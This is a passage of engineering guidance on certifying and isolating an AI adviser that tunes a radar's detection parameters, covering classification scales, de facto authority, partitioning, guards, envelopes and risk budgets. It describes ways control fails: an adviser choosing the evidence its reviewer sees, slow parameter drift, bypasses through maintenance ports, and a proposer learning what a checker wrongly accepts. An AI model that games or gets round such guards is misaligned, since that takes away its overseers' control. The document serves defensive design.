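When in doubt, applicants must assume the higher level. A system that can operate at several levels is classified at the highest, even if it rarely operates there. EASA addresses severity separately through assurance levels, and said in 2024 that it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the most demanding assurance levels.

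Readers can confuse the two sets of letter labels. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still uses the military categories but letters them A to E, so its category D covers influential software, whereas ISO/IEC's level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function.

### The radar adviser on each scale

Four versions of the radar adviser could be built around the same trained model. One sends a report to an engineer, who tests any new value before installing it. Another proposes values to an operator, who accepts or rejects them on a screen. A third, the envelope version, sets values itself, but a guard blocks any combination outside the approved envelope. The fourth, the free version, can set any value.

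| Version | *MIL-STD-882E* category (index) | ISO/IEC usage level | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to an engineer | 4 (3) | B2 during development, C in service | 1B |
| Proposes to an operator | 3 (2) | A2, or C if its failure is not critical | 1B, possibly 2A |
| Sets values inside the envelope | 2 (1), possibly 3 (2) | A1, arguably D | 2A to 3B, depending on the user |
| Sets values freely | 1 (1) | A1 | 2A to 3B, depending on the user |

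Even the report version's category is open to some dispute. *MIL-STD-882E* uses "safety-related" only for less severe harm, and category 4 covers "safety-related" information, so a literal reading would put a report about aircraft detection in category 3. But the standard also gives an index for category 4 software with catastrophic consequences, and Tran and colleagues take the category to cover information that nobody needs to act on at once, which fits the report. The engineer's checks could reduce the burden further, because EASA argues that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

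The proposal version belongs in category 3 only if the radar has independent safeguards as well as the operator's approval. On EASA's scale, accepting or amending a suggested radio frequency is an example of 1B, so accepting a suggested threshold should also be 1B. If one click sets off a series of automatic changes, 2A fits better.

The scales differ most on the envelope version. An applicant could argue for level D on ISO/IEC's scale because the adviser cannot cause a failure of the safety function if engineers have shown that every combination in the envelope keeps that function within its requirements and the guard blocks all others. A certifier could reply that the adviser still makes automatic decisions in a safety-relevant system, which is the definition of A1. The classification determines whether the adviser may keep learning in service and whether it needs any AI-specific evidence.

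Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the envelope version is in category 2 unless its guard qualifies it for category 3. Tran and colleagues count hardware, software and people as independent actors, so a guard that must approve each value could qualify. But category 3 also requires safeguards for each hazard, including a value that is inside the envelope but wrong for the conditions. If the envelope version stays in category 2, it needs the same work as the free version, because both have index 1 when the outcome could be catastrophic.

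EASA's levels don't distinguish the envelope version from the free one. The classification excludes components that contain no machine learning, such as the guard, and depends only on what the user can do. Either version is Level 2 if the operator can intervene in every change, and Level 3A if the operator only responds to alerts. The guard matters in the safety assessment, where engineers choose an architecture and then allocate assurance levels.

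Adding a monitor does not necessarily move the free version out of category 1, because category 2 requires enough time to detect the problem and intervene. A monitor would need about 150 looks at known targets to detect that Pd had fallen from 0.81 to 0.71, but a tracker that tolerates only two misses could drop an aircraft's track after three.

### Testing for de facto authority

These classifications all hold only if the reviewer would stop a bad value. Otherwise, the adviser has de facto authority, which means it has control in practice because people accept its proposals without effective review. EASA warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and that people may trust AI output too much or too little. The answers to four questions show whether a review is effective.

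1. Does the value stay out of the running system if the reviewer does nothing?
2. Does the reviewer have evidence that the adviser neither produced nor selected?
3. Does the reviewer have the time and knowledge to reach a separate conclusion?
4. Do reviewers reject unsafe proposals in practice?

If any answer is no, engineers should classify the adviser as if it set the values itself. The middle two questions adapt Tran and colleagues' criteria for independent controllers, which must receive data from different sources and make their own decisions.

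The fourth question needs an experiment. A high acceptance rate could reflect good advice rather than careless review, so the relevant measure is how often reviewers accept a proposal they should have rejected. Engineers can measure this on a test copy of the radar by inserting proposals known to be unsafe. If reviewers reject 29 out of 29, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such proposals would get through, because at a rate of one in ten the chance of 29 straight rejections is below 5%. That is still weak evidence for a function on which lives depend, and reviewers may be more careful if they know about the test.

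### Hard cases

Some designs apply a proposal automatically if the operator has not responded within, say, 30 seconds. This fails the first question, because silence counts as approval. If the adviser makes 50 proposals a day and the operator deals with 80% of them in time, ten a day take effect without review. Because the adviser then has authority and the operator only a veto, the design moves from category 3 to category 2 at best, from A2 to A1, and from 1B to at least 2A. The simplest remedy is to let unanswered proposals expire. If the existing setting has become unsafe in the meantime, the radar should switch to a verified fallback parameter set, not to an unreviewed value.

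An adviser that also filters the alarm list is harder to classify. An operator cannot respond to a hidden alarm, and hiding one could have much the same effect as suppressing the warning did on Guam. Yet EASA's Level 1A includes organising incoming information, so a developer could present the filter as one of the most modest uses of AI. *MIL-STD-882E* puts software in category 2 if it displays information that requires immediate operator action, which means index 1 for a collision warning. The military classification is more convincing here. The filter can also hide evidence the operator needs to judge the adviser's other proposals, such as a flood of false alarms after a threshold change. Sorting the alarms without removing any would give the adviser less power, although an alarm at the bottom of a long list may still go unread.

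Finally, an adviser may choose the data that its reviewer sees. Suppose it proposes cutting the radar's Pfa from 10^-6 to 10^-8 and illustrates the effect with recordings of large aircraft at 30 dB. Their Pd falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, which looks like a small loss for removing 99% of false alarms. These figures are correct, but they leave out aircraft at 15 dB, whose Pd falls from 0.52 to 0.36. This can happen without deception, since an adviser trained mostly on strong echoes might choose the same recordings. The proposal fails the second question, and the reviewer's approval no longer justifies category 3. A fixed set of test recordings, chosen by someone else and including weak targets, would solve the problem.

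### Should AI adjust these parameters at all?

Speed is one argument for letting the AI adjust parameters directly. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a hydrogen leak develops within seconds and operators must respond within minutes, while a conventional simulation of the gas takes hours. Their models produce a forecast in seconds. This speed is a good reason to use AI, but not necessarily to give it authority, and the researchers leave the decision to the operators. The argument for authority is stronger when a person could not respond in time even with an instant recommendation, as with Gopal and Rouil's controller for a jamming detector.

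Supporters can also point to better performance in changing conditions. For example, one of Gopal and Rouil's learned controllers reduced false alarms. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. On this view, withholding authority also carries risk, because people remain exposed to failures caused by settings that no longer suit the conditions.

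Opponents can reply that fast adaptation does not require AI. Acito and colleagues achieved it with a table that engineers can check in advance, and Gopal and Rouil's best fixed setting detected slightly more jamming than either learned controller. Supporters answer that tables become unmanageable as the number of conditions grows, and that a fixed setting with many false alarms may be unusable. Engineers can find out which side is right for their application by comparing the AI with the best conventional method instead of the factory default.

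The main objection to letting the AI adjust parameters directly is that nobody can fully verify its behaviour. ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning moves a system away from the behaviour engineers tested, and can overweight common data and neglect rare but critical conditions. Even without continuous learning, the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

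Supporters can respond by freezing the model and putting a guard between it and the radar. Engineers then have to verify the guard and the envelope, which are both conventional, instead of the neural network. This protects well against extreme values but less well against values that are usually acceptable and wrong at a particular moment. It also depends on the envelope covering the conditions the radar will meet. An envelope derived for uniform clutter, for example, may not hold at a shoreline.

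The other objection concerns responsibility, because an operator who is nominally in charge of a fast controller could be blamed for a change that no one had time to stop. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 but expects that it will need to be reassessed at Level 3. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 in June. Supporters can reply that human approval does not guarantee clear responsibility either, as the missing approval record at Guam shows, and that whoever approves an envelope can accept responsibility for every value inside it. But even a complete log of changes does not establish who should have prevented a bad one, so the organisation has to name that person before the system goes into service.

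Direct adjustment is therefore easiest to justify when operating conditions change faster than people can review proposals, no simpler rule can keep up, and engineers can define an envelope that covers those conditions. The baseline radar mostly fails to meet the first two criteria. Its CA-CFAR detector already adjusts to changes in noise power, and its window and Pfa depend mainly on terrain and traffic, which change slowly enough for an engineer to review a report. A radar facing a jammer that changes tactics within seconds might justify the envelope version. The free version's benefit would have to come from values that engineers had not shown to be safe.

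## Isolating the adviser from the parameters it advises on

The ratings in the previous section assume that the adviser can affect the radar only through its proposals. But as Rushby explained in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), when programs share a computer, a faulty one can monopolise the processor, corrupt another program's memory or send commands to another program's equipment, and the other program can do almost nothing to protect itself. Isolating the adviser means closing all of these routes and leaving one narrow channel to the guard, which accepts or rejects each proposal.

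### Separating memory and processor time

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. A fault in one computer rarely spread, but a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors. Putting several functions on one computer saves weight and money but requires partitioning, which keeps each program within its own share of memory and processor time. Rushby's standard is that partitioning must contain faults as well as separate computers would.

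A circuit in the processor checks every memory access and blocks any that falls outside the program's own area. A small control program called a kernel divides processor time by running each partition in fixed slots and stopping it at the end of its slot, whether or not it has finished. If the baseline radar's antenna turns once every five seconds, the kernel could reserve four seconds of each turn for the detector and one for the adviser.

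The separation then depends on the software that enforces the partitions. If that is a full operating system, engineers have a great deal of code to verify. Rushby describes an alternative in which a minimal kernel does only the partitioning and each partition has its own operating-system services, so the separation relies only on the kernel and the hardware. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing partitioned avionics software, points out that conforming to ARINC 653, a standard for such software, does not in itself prove that the partitions are robust.

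Partitioning takes effort, but it makes verification easier. Without partitions, a fault in a minor program could disable a critical one, so the minor program needs the same level of verification evidence as the critical one. For an adviser built on a neural network, developers may have no way to produce that evidence.

Separate hardware is usually the simpler choice for a ground radar, which has room for a second computer and can tolerate a slow adviser. An implanted device has little space or battery power to spare, so it will more likely need partitions on a shared processor. Partitions do not help if that processor breaks down, which is a reason to duplicate the hardware.

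### One writer and a one-way copy of the data

Only the guard should be able to write to the live parameters. If the components share a computer, the kernel can make the memory that holds the parameters writable for the guard, read-only for the detector and inaccessible to the adviser. If they run on separate computers, designers provide no connection from the adviser to the detector.

The guard should also replace the whole parameter set at once. It can write the new set into a spare area, then switch the detector to it between antenna turns. If it changed values one at a time, the detector might briefly combine a new window of 8 cells with the old multiplier, the unsafe mismatch described earlier.

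Parameters that interact should share one guard. In Rushby's aircraft example, the autothrottle controlled engine thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, each on its own computer. Thrust and pitch both affect speed and height, so the two systems kept disturbing each other. Separate advisers for the detector and the tracker could also disturb each other if each had its own guard.

The adviser should get copies of the data it needs on noise levels, detections and current settings. If it read the detector's memory directly, it could lock the data while reading and make the detector wait. The copies should travel over a one-way path. The strictest option is a data diode, an optical link with only a transmitter at the radar's end and only a receiver at the adviser's. The radar sends without waiting for a reply, so a slow adviser loses data but doesn't delay the radar. The adviser's proposals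 come back over a different connection, which leads only to the guard.

This arrangement fits existing practice in industrial plants. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, language models typically run in a company's business network and may use data exported from the control network. CISA also warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to bypass safety measures, and can use collected operating data to plan more precise attacks. The radar should therefore export only the data the adviser needs, and the guard should treat every proposal as if an attacker might have written it.

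### Protecting stored parameter sets

Parameter sets can also be damaged or altered in storage or on the way to the radar. A version number identifies each set. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, reveals accidental damage. Random corruption gets past a 32-bit checksum only about once in four billion cases. But anyone who deliberately edits the file can calculate a new checksum. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce one, while the radar can check it with a public key. The adviser must have no access to the secret key.

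The signed file should also specify the hardware and software for which engineers approved the settings. Trinh and colleagues' fall detector, for example, needed a different threshold for each direction-finding method. If the file specifies the method, the detector can reject settings meant for the other one. It should also reject outdated settings, even those with a valid signature, so that nobody can reinstall withdrawn settings. The only exception is the designated fallback.

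If the adviser can change settings within an approved envelope, an engineer cannot sign every set, so the engineer signs the envelope and the guard signs and logs each set it accepts. A signature proves who approved a setting and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the setting is safe. For example, the FAA could have signed the one-mile ring at Guam, and it would still have been unsafe.

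### When the adviser stops

If the adviser fails, the radar should keep using its current settings. The detector must never wait for the adviser, and a partly received proposal must have no effect. Engineers can test this by playing the same recording through the detector twice, cutting the adviser's power partway through a message in one run, and checking that the detections are identical.

Every temporary setting should have an expiry time, and the timer should run in the guard. Otherwise, if the guard accepts a higher threshold for a rainstorm and the adviser fails before the rain stops, nothing will propose lowering the threshold again, and the radar will keep missing weak echoes.

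### Narrowing the proposal channel

The widest channel is a command shell, which accepts any instruction the operating system can carry out. In *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with this access took processors offline, rewrote disk-scheduling settings and changed the server's overall tuning profile while tuning a Linux server running a database test.

TuxBot is not safety-critical, since its purpose is to make servers run faster. Its language model fills in fields for parameters on a fixed list of up to 41, and each field accepts only one type of value. A conventional validator checks the values and some of the dependencies between them before writing them to the operating system. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in force.

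Liargkovas and colleagues tested TuxBot on 13 live workloads, where it improved performance over the default settings by an average of 72.5% once tuning had finished. Their comparison with conventional tuning algorithms reveals more about the channel, because every algorithm used the same typed interface. On two workloads, the conventional algorithms still overloaded the server, and it did not recover during the session. Excluding those two workloads, even TuxBot did worse than the default settings in about 17% of tuning intervals. An adviser restricted to typed fields can't change the wrong parameter but can still choose a bad value for the right one. The experiments measured performance, cost and stability, but not how many bad proposals the validator caught.

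Two features of TuxBot would be unsuitable for a radar. The model's reply can include "optional commands", which would give the model shell access again if any software executed them. The tuning logic and the validator are also part of one Python system on the server being tuned, and that same system restores the original settings when a session ends. In a safety-critical design, the checking and restoring should happen in a separate partition that keeps working if the tuner crashes.

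For the baseline radar, a proposal could consist of four fields.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Window size, N | 8, 16 or 32 cells |
| Pfa | Five values from 10^-7 to 10^-5 |
| Starting version | Version number of the parameter set that the adviser wants to change |
| Expiry | A time no more than 24 hours ahead |

This allows only 15 combinations of window and Pfa, few enough for engineers to test each one in advance. There is no field for the multiplier, which the guard calculates from the other two values, so the adviser cannot pair a window of 8 cells with a multiplier meant for 16. The starting version lets the guard discard a proposal if the settings have changed since the adviser prepared it. Range limits catch slips such as the +30 dB that Ahmad and colleagues' language model entered instead of −30. The adviser can still explain its reasons in ordinary language, but that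 text should go to the reviewer's screen and the log, not to the guard.

An adviser can also propose goals and leave the settings to conventional software. *Generative AI-Enabled Mission-Aware Radio Orchestration for RIS-Assisted LEO Satellite ISAC Systems* (Tilahun and Kang, 2026) describes such a controller for a satellite that both carries data and senses a target. A language model turns an operator's instruction into seven values: three priorities for data rate, sensing and fairness between users, two minimum requirements for data rate and sensing, and two values that set where a conventional optimiser starts its search. The software runs the model three times and combines the answers, and a validator then moves any out-of-range value back into range. The optimiser calculates the beam coefficients, the numbers that steer the antenna, and the model cannot set them or override the power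 limits. The controller stores the validated values and uses the model again only when the instruction changes, so it could keep adjusting the beams without the model.

Tilahun and Kang tested this only in simulation, with 36 instructions and 100 sets of radio conditions for each. On instructions that combined goals in unfamiliar ways, the model ranked the priorities correctly 91.7% of the time, or 94.4% with three worked examples in its prompt.

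The weak point is that the model also supplies the minimum requirements, which determine the configurations the optimiser may choose. If the model sets the sensing requirement too low, the optimiser can satisfy every constraint and still sense poorly. The baseline radar would have the same problem if its adviser could relax the limit on missing an aircraft at 20 dB three times in a row from 1% to 3%. A Pfa of 10^-8, which gives 2.4%, would then pass. The adviser must not be able to change the requirement its proposals have to meet.

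*From Intents to Actions*, Ericsson's design for a telecom network, has the narrowest of the three channels, because its adviser can answer only "increase", "decrease" or "no change". A separate module, the adaptor, calculates the step size. In one example, the network was supposed to give each user at least 7.00 Mbps but averaged 6.92. The adviser chose "decrease", and the adaptor lowered the requirement by 0.08 Mbps. Fixed limits cap the size of each step, the number of steps per alert and the total range, and require a wait between steps. If the language model becomes unreliable, written rules can take over.

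In a simulated network, relaxing the requirement in this way raised total throughput by 4.79% compared with a rigid requirement. The comparison didn't include an adviser free to choose its own step sizes, so it doesn't show how much protection the narrow channel gives.

A direction-only adviser can still cause slow drift. The network controller's allowance of steps resets with each alert. If the baseline radar's adviser could cut Pfa by 20% three times per alert, seven alerts could take it from 10^-6 to below 10^-8, and only a fixed lower limit on Pfa would stop the drift.

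### ARYA's claim of a physics-only control loop

Some designers keep machine learning out of the control loop altogether. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs, say in *ARYA* that the company's defence guidance system does this. Fourteen models based on physical equations estimate positions, predict trajectories and steer. Three machine-learning models predict manoeuvres, anomalies and the effects of weather, but they only inform the operator and cannot override the guidance.

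The evidence for the separation is thin. Dobrin and Chmiel report accuracies of 97% to 99% for the three advisory models, but these measure the quality of the advice, not whether it can reach the controls. They also report that the company's "Safety Kernel", a separate process that must sign every operation that changes the system's state, blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it, but they don't describe the attempts or say who made them. Even if the 40 were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence, and real attackers look for the weakest point rather than choosing at random. They report no test of the guidance loop's separation specifically.

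The paper also describes exceptions that a reviewer would need to examine. By default, a person must approve each action before the guidance system carries it out, but the end user can change that level of autonomy. ARYA's general rules let developers use less transparent models where performance is critical, with checks afterwards. An operator who routinely follows the manoeuvre predictions could also let them determine the system's actions in practice, however well the software separates the predictions from the controls.

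### What defeats isolation

Isolation and checking are most valuable when the adviser and the guard fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the adviser makes a dangerous proposal in 1% of situations and the guard misses 1% of those proposals. A dangerous value then gets through in one situation in 10,000. But if a fifth of the adviser's errors come from something that also makes the guard miss them, the figure rises to about one in 480. Shared sensors or training data can produce this kind of joint failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An overloaded processor or a maintenance port can also cause harm without involving the guard.

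**Shared sensors** can mislead every component in the same way. Suppose water in the antenna's cabling weakens all echoes by 5 dB but leaves the receiver's noise unchanged. An aircraft that should appear at 20 dB appears at 15 dB, and its Pd falls from 0.81 to 0.52. The noise readings and the false-alarm rate still look normal. A guard that calculates Pd for a 20 dB aircraft still gets 0.81, because its data don't show the loss.

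In *From Intents to Actions*, the network controller's adviser and adaptor similarly depend on the same measured average. If that average read far too low, the adviser would choose "decrease" and the adaptor would calculate a large step, leaving only the fixed limits to contain the error.

A reviewer can find such dependencies by tracing each input of the adviser, the guard and the monitor back to its source and marking any source that appears more than once. The reviewer can then create the fault on a test radar, for example by inserting a 5 dB attenuator in the receiving line. If no component reports a problem, the radar needs evidence from another source, such as replies from aircraft transponders.

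**Shared processor load** can harm detection even if no parameter changes. Fixed time slots don't fully prevent this, because the cores of a modern chip usually share a connection to memory. An adviser on its own core can slow the detector by using that connection heavily. Suppose the detector normally needs 3.5 of the 4 seconds in each turn, and the adviser's memory traffic makes it take a third longer. The detector then finishes only six-sevenths of the cells, and average Pd at 20 dB falls from 0.81 to 0.69, which is slightly worse than cutting Pfa to 10^-8. If the detector always processes the cells in the same order, it misses every aircraft in the last part of the turn.

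A test with the adviser running normally could miss delays that its memory traffic causes in the detector, because both programs may have the most work in heavy clutter. Reviewers should replace the adviser with a program that generates as much memory traffic as possible, play the busiest recordings through the detector, and check that it finishes every turn on time.

A maintenance port may let technicians write directly to the live parameters. If a technician runs the adviser on a laptop and plugs that laptop into the port, the adviser can bypass the guard through a route that isn't on any diagram of the radar. Software updaters, backup tools and remote-administration accounts can create similar routes.

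Reviewers can look for bypasses by searching the code for every instruction that writes to the parameter memory. They can also stop the guard on a test radar and try to change a harmless parameter by every available means. Any change that succeeds reveals a bypass. Technicians may still need the port to repair a radar whose guard has failed, so the safest arrangement is a physical switch that takes the radar out of service whenever the port can write.

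**Limits derived from the adviser's training data** are harder to spot because the guard accepts the adviser's proposals. Suppose engineers train the adviser on recordings made over open water and use the same recordings to set the window sizes the guard accepts. Over open water, widening the window from 16 to 32 cells raises Pd slightly without increasing false alarms, so the adviser proposes 32 and the guard accepts it. But just inland of the shoreline described earlier, Pfa is about 4.3 × 10^-4 with 32 cells, compared with 3.6 × 10^-4 with 16. The wider window also doubles the width of the coastal strip where Pfa is elevated.

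Gopal and Rouil's controllers performed poorly against a kind of jammer missing from their training. Limits drawn from the same training recordings would have given no warning of this.

Reviewers should ask for a list of the recordings used to set each of the guard's limits and compare it with the adviser's training set. If the two overlap, reviewers should test the limits on conditions missing from both, chosen by someone who knows the site. Where a formula exists, as it does for the baseline radar, engineers can calculate the limits for shorelines and neighbouring aircraft without recordings.

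## Checking a proposed value before it takes effect

The guard checks whether the radar can safely use a proposed value. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that every change that takes effect is safe, however bad the adviser, if an exact, trusted verifier has to accept every change and a safe alternative always exists when it rejects one. The main difficulty in meeting these conditions is making the verifier exact.

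Some published designs have no verifier. *RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to correct a drone's settings during simulated flights. The prompt lists each parameter's permitted range and step size, and the software uploads whatever the model returns. Across 1,421 faulty configurations, the repairs succeeded in 97% of cases with one model and 82% with another. With the second model, 209 missions failed even after repairs. Listing a range in the prompt may guide the model, but enforcing that range requires conventional code outside the model.

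### The checks in order

The guard can run its checks roughly in order of how much computation they need, starting with the least, and it rejects a proposal that fails any of them. In the examples below, the adviser proposes the baseline radar's window N and multiplier a directly. The narrower proposal channel described earlier would prevent some of these errors, but not every system has one.

| Check | What it catches in the baseline radar |
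|---|---|
| Format and units | A multiplier of 13.4, which is 21.9 expressed in decibels |
| Validity of the evidence cited | A change based on noise recordings made before a receiver repair |
| Permission | A change to the low-altitude warning from an adviser that may tune only the detector |
| Range of each value | A multiplier of 219, from a misplaced decimal point |
| Joint constraints | A window of 8 cells with a multiplier of 21.9 |
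| Step size | A jump from one end of the permitted range to the other |
| Total drift from the baseline | The last of ten small increases |
| Trial without effect | A setting that causes a flood of false alarms along one shoreline |
| Staged application | Trouble that appears only in live use, while it affects a single sector |
| Rollback | Trouble that appears after the whole radar has switched |

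Unit errors are dangerous because the wrong number can look reasonable. A guard with a wide range of 10 to 40 would accept a multiplier of 13.4 given in the wrong unit, and the false-alarm probability (Pfa) would rise from 10^-6 to 5.9 × 10^-5. Each proposal should therefore state its unit, and the guard should reject any proposal whose unit is wrong or missing.

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that repair cloud systems. Its example is a database whose main copy stops responding. If the main copy has crashed, promoting a backup restores service. But if it is still running behind a broken network link, promoting the backup leaves two main copies that accept conflicting changes. The guard allows a change only if the change is safe under every explanation in its model that independent measurements haven't ruled out. If the change would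 be unsafe under any of those remaining explanations, the guard can order a read-only test to narrow them down. The number of AI models that agree doesn't affect the decision, because they may all be reading the same faulty sensor.

The baseline radar needs the same rule because rain and a failing receiver amplifier can both add false alarms. Raising the detection threshold for an hour may be reasonable in rain, but it would hide a failing amplifier. The guard could require a weather report or a receiver test before it accepts the change.

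A verifier this strict can make an adviser useless. In a pilot with 40 cases and five language models, He and Yu's strict verifier blocked every unsafe action, but it also blocked all 19 repairs that should have gone ahead. It discarded 140 of the 284 proofs the models submitted. He and Yu later gave the models a fixed form for their proofs and let them retry after a formatting error.

Conditions can also change after the check but before the value takes effect. An operator may withdraw the adviser's permission, or the rain may stop. The guard should repeat the permission and evidence checks immediately before it writes the new set.

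The same rules have to apply in every operating state. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) found 564 configurations that a popular drone program rejects before take-off but accepts in flight, when a bad setting can do more harm.

### An approved envelope for the radar

Suppose the baseline radar must have a Pd of at least 0.5 for an aircraft at 15 dB and a Pfa of at most 10^-5, with a window of 16 cells. The false-alarm requirement sets the lowest permissible multiplier:

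a ≥ 16((10^-5)^(−1/16) − 1) = 16.9.

Solving the formula for Pd in the same way gives the highest:

a ≤ 16(1 + S)(0.5^(−1/16) − 1) = 23.1,

where S is 31.6, the signal-to-noise ratio at 15 dB. The multiplier must therefore stay between 16.9 and 23.1. At the lower end, controllers see ten false alarms per turn and Pd at 15 dB is 0.60. At the upper end, they see about six false alarms in ten turns and Pd is 0.50. The earlier requirement, a chance below 1% of missing an aircraft at 20 dB three times in a row, would allow multipliers up to 24.7, so the 15 dB requirement is the stricter of the two.

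The limits move when the window changes.

| Window N | Lowest a for Pfa ≤ 10^-5 | Highest a for Pd ≥ 0.5 at 15 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.7 | 23.6 |
| 16 | 16.9 | 23.1 |
| 32 | 13.9 | 22.9 |

With 8 cells, no multiplier meets both requirements. The proposal channel in the previous section allows 15 combinations of window and Pfa. If its five Pfa values are half a power of ten apart, eight combinations pass, three with 16 cells and all five with 32. These results assume uniform noise. At the shoreline described earlier, even the baseline setting has a Pfa of 3.6 × 10^-4, so that site needs its own envelope.

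### Where simple range and step checks fail

If the guard checked the window and the multiplier against separate ranges, 8 to 32 cells and 16.9 to 23.1, it would accept the mismatch described earlier, a window of 8 cells with a multiplier of 21.9. Controllers would then see 26 false alarms per turn. The probability of detection at 15 dB would stay at 0.52, so a trial that counted only missed aircraft would not reveal the problem.

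Drone settings can also be unsafe in combination even when each value is within its recommended range. Han, Ma and colleagues searched for such combinations in ArduPilot, a widely used flight-control program. They confirmed in simulation that 2,036 of them made the drone unstable, and confirmed 106 of these on real drones. Because the researchers were looking for bad combinations, these counts don't show how often a user would encounter one.

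Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, explain where such interactions come from. A drone's controller typically has three settings, which determine how strongly it responds to the current error (P), to the accumulated error (I) and to the error's rate of change (D). In the textbook model, the drone is stable only if

(P + c₁)(D + c₂) > I,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the drone, and each factor on the left and I are positive. The highest safe value of I therefore depends on the other two settings. In simulated flight, the true boundary was often jagged and differed from the formula, and it changed with the flight mode. Wang and colleagues started from the formula and corrected the boundary by simulation. Of the combinations that their method classed as invalid, 92% really were. A guard depends more on the opposite figure, the share of combinations classed as valid that are in fact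 dangerous, and the 92% does not reveal it.

A limit on step size does not prevent the slow drift described earlier. If the guard lets the adviser raise the multiplier by up to 5% at a time, ten steps can take it from 21.9 to 35.7, past the 34.6 that corresponds to a Pfa of 10^-8. Pd at 15 dB falls from 0.52 to 0.35, but no single step lowers it by as much as two percentage points. Engineers would need more than 5,000 looks at known targets to detect the first step's effect reliably.

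Measuring from the baseline prevents a series of small steps from adding up to too large a change. The envelope allows the first step, to 23.0, but not the second, to 24.2. The step limit is still useful inside the envelope because it makes the effect of each change smaller and easier to trace.

Where no formula exists, engineers may still be able to limit total drift. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a check that accepts any change within a fixed distance of a verified baseline. The distance is the baseline's safety margin divided by the fastest rate at which a change can reduce that margin. For the radar, the margin is 0.0175, since Pd is 0.5175 at the baseline and must not fall below 0.5. Within the envelope, raising the multiplier by one unit lowers Pd by at most 0.018. The multiplier can therefore rise by about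 0.98, to 22.9, slightly less than the exact limit of 23.1. In other systems, the difficulty is proving the maximum rate, since an estimate from tests may be too low.

### Trials, staged application and rollback

A trial runs the proposed setting on a second copy of the detector, whose output goes to a log and never to the controllers' screens. The trial can use live data or a fixed set of recordings, and it tests the setting against features the formula leaves out, such as shorelines and buildings.

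False alarms are much easier to test this way than missed aircraft. If 300,000 independent cells known to contain only noise produce no detection, engineers can be 95% confident that Pfa is below 10^-5. The baseline radar tests more cells than that in a single turn. To measure Pd, engineers need real aircraft with known echo strength, or artificial echoes added to the recorded signal. A guard that accepts a setting after one quiet hour of live data has tested mainly for false alarms.

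After a successful trial, the guard can apply the setting to one sector of the sky, preferably one with little traffic, and extend it in stages. It keeps the previous parameters in memory so that it can restore them without the adviser's help. The guard should also read the new values back from the detector, because a change can fail without an error message.

*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) implements most of this sequence for databases. The system checks that proposed settings are compatible, confirms that they took effect, and recovers if something fails. The compatibility check matters because, for example, PostgreSQL will not start if its log is set to minimal detail while the number of processes that send the log to other servers is set above zero. After a failure, AgenticDB either repairs the configuration or rolls it back. A safety-critical guard should only roll back,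 because a repair is a new proposal and needs all the checks again. The guard must also confirm that the old settings are still approved, since they may not be after a software update.

### How small risks add up

A statistical test sometimes passes a bad proposal by chance. Suppose each unacceptable proposal has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight such proposals passes is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. An adviser that submits one proposal a day could reach that figure in eight days.

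The assumption of independence may also be too optimistic. According to *Maestro Order* (2026), a checker's rate of wrong acceptances tends to rise as the proposer discovers what the checker wrongly accepts. An adviser that resubmits slight variations of a rejected proposal gets another chance at a wrong acceptance each time. If the guard reports its reasons, the adviser may also learn which faults the test misses.

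Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, deal with both problems by budgeting the risk over the system's whole life. They fix δ, the total probability of ever accepting a version with too high an error rate. Apart from a small reserve, they divide it so that the r-th proposal receives

δ_r = 6δ/(π²r²).

The terms 1/r² add up to π²/6, so the shares never total more than δ, however many proposals arrive. With a budget of 5% and no reserve, the first proposal gets 3.0% and the eighth gets 0.05%. The chance that any of the eight passes wrongly is then at most 4.6% instead of 34%. Later tests need more data to have the same chance of passing a good proposal, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of r. By a standard approximation, the eighth test needs about 2.3 times as much data as the first.

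The test data must also be new. The checker simulates them only after freezing each proposed version, so the proposer cannot have fitted the version to them.

Sun and colleagues tried this with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposing changes to two AI analysts. One analyst judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance as the original does, and the other decided whether a shopping application should launch a new feature. The limit on wrong "yes" answers was 5%. The model proposed one change in each of ten rounds, and Sun and colleagues repeated the ten rounds 20 times for each rule for accepting changes.

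| How changes were accepted | Runs over the limit, drug analyst | Runs over the limit, product analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 100% | 60% |
| If performance improved | 100% | 95% |
| If it passed a fixed set of test cases | 20% | 0% |
| Only from a menu tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Lifetime budget with new data | 0% | 0% |

Accepting every change that improved performance was the worst policy for the product analyst, with an error rate of up to 82%. The lifetime budget also let useful changes through. Statistical power is the ability to reach a correct "yes", and the final analysts had 82% and 96% of the power of analysts chosen with near-perfect knowledge of each version's error rate. The menu tested in advance reached 52% and 80%, because it could not include rules the model invented along the way.

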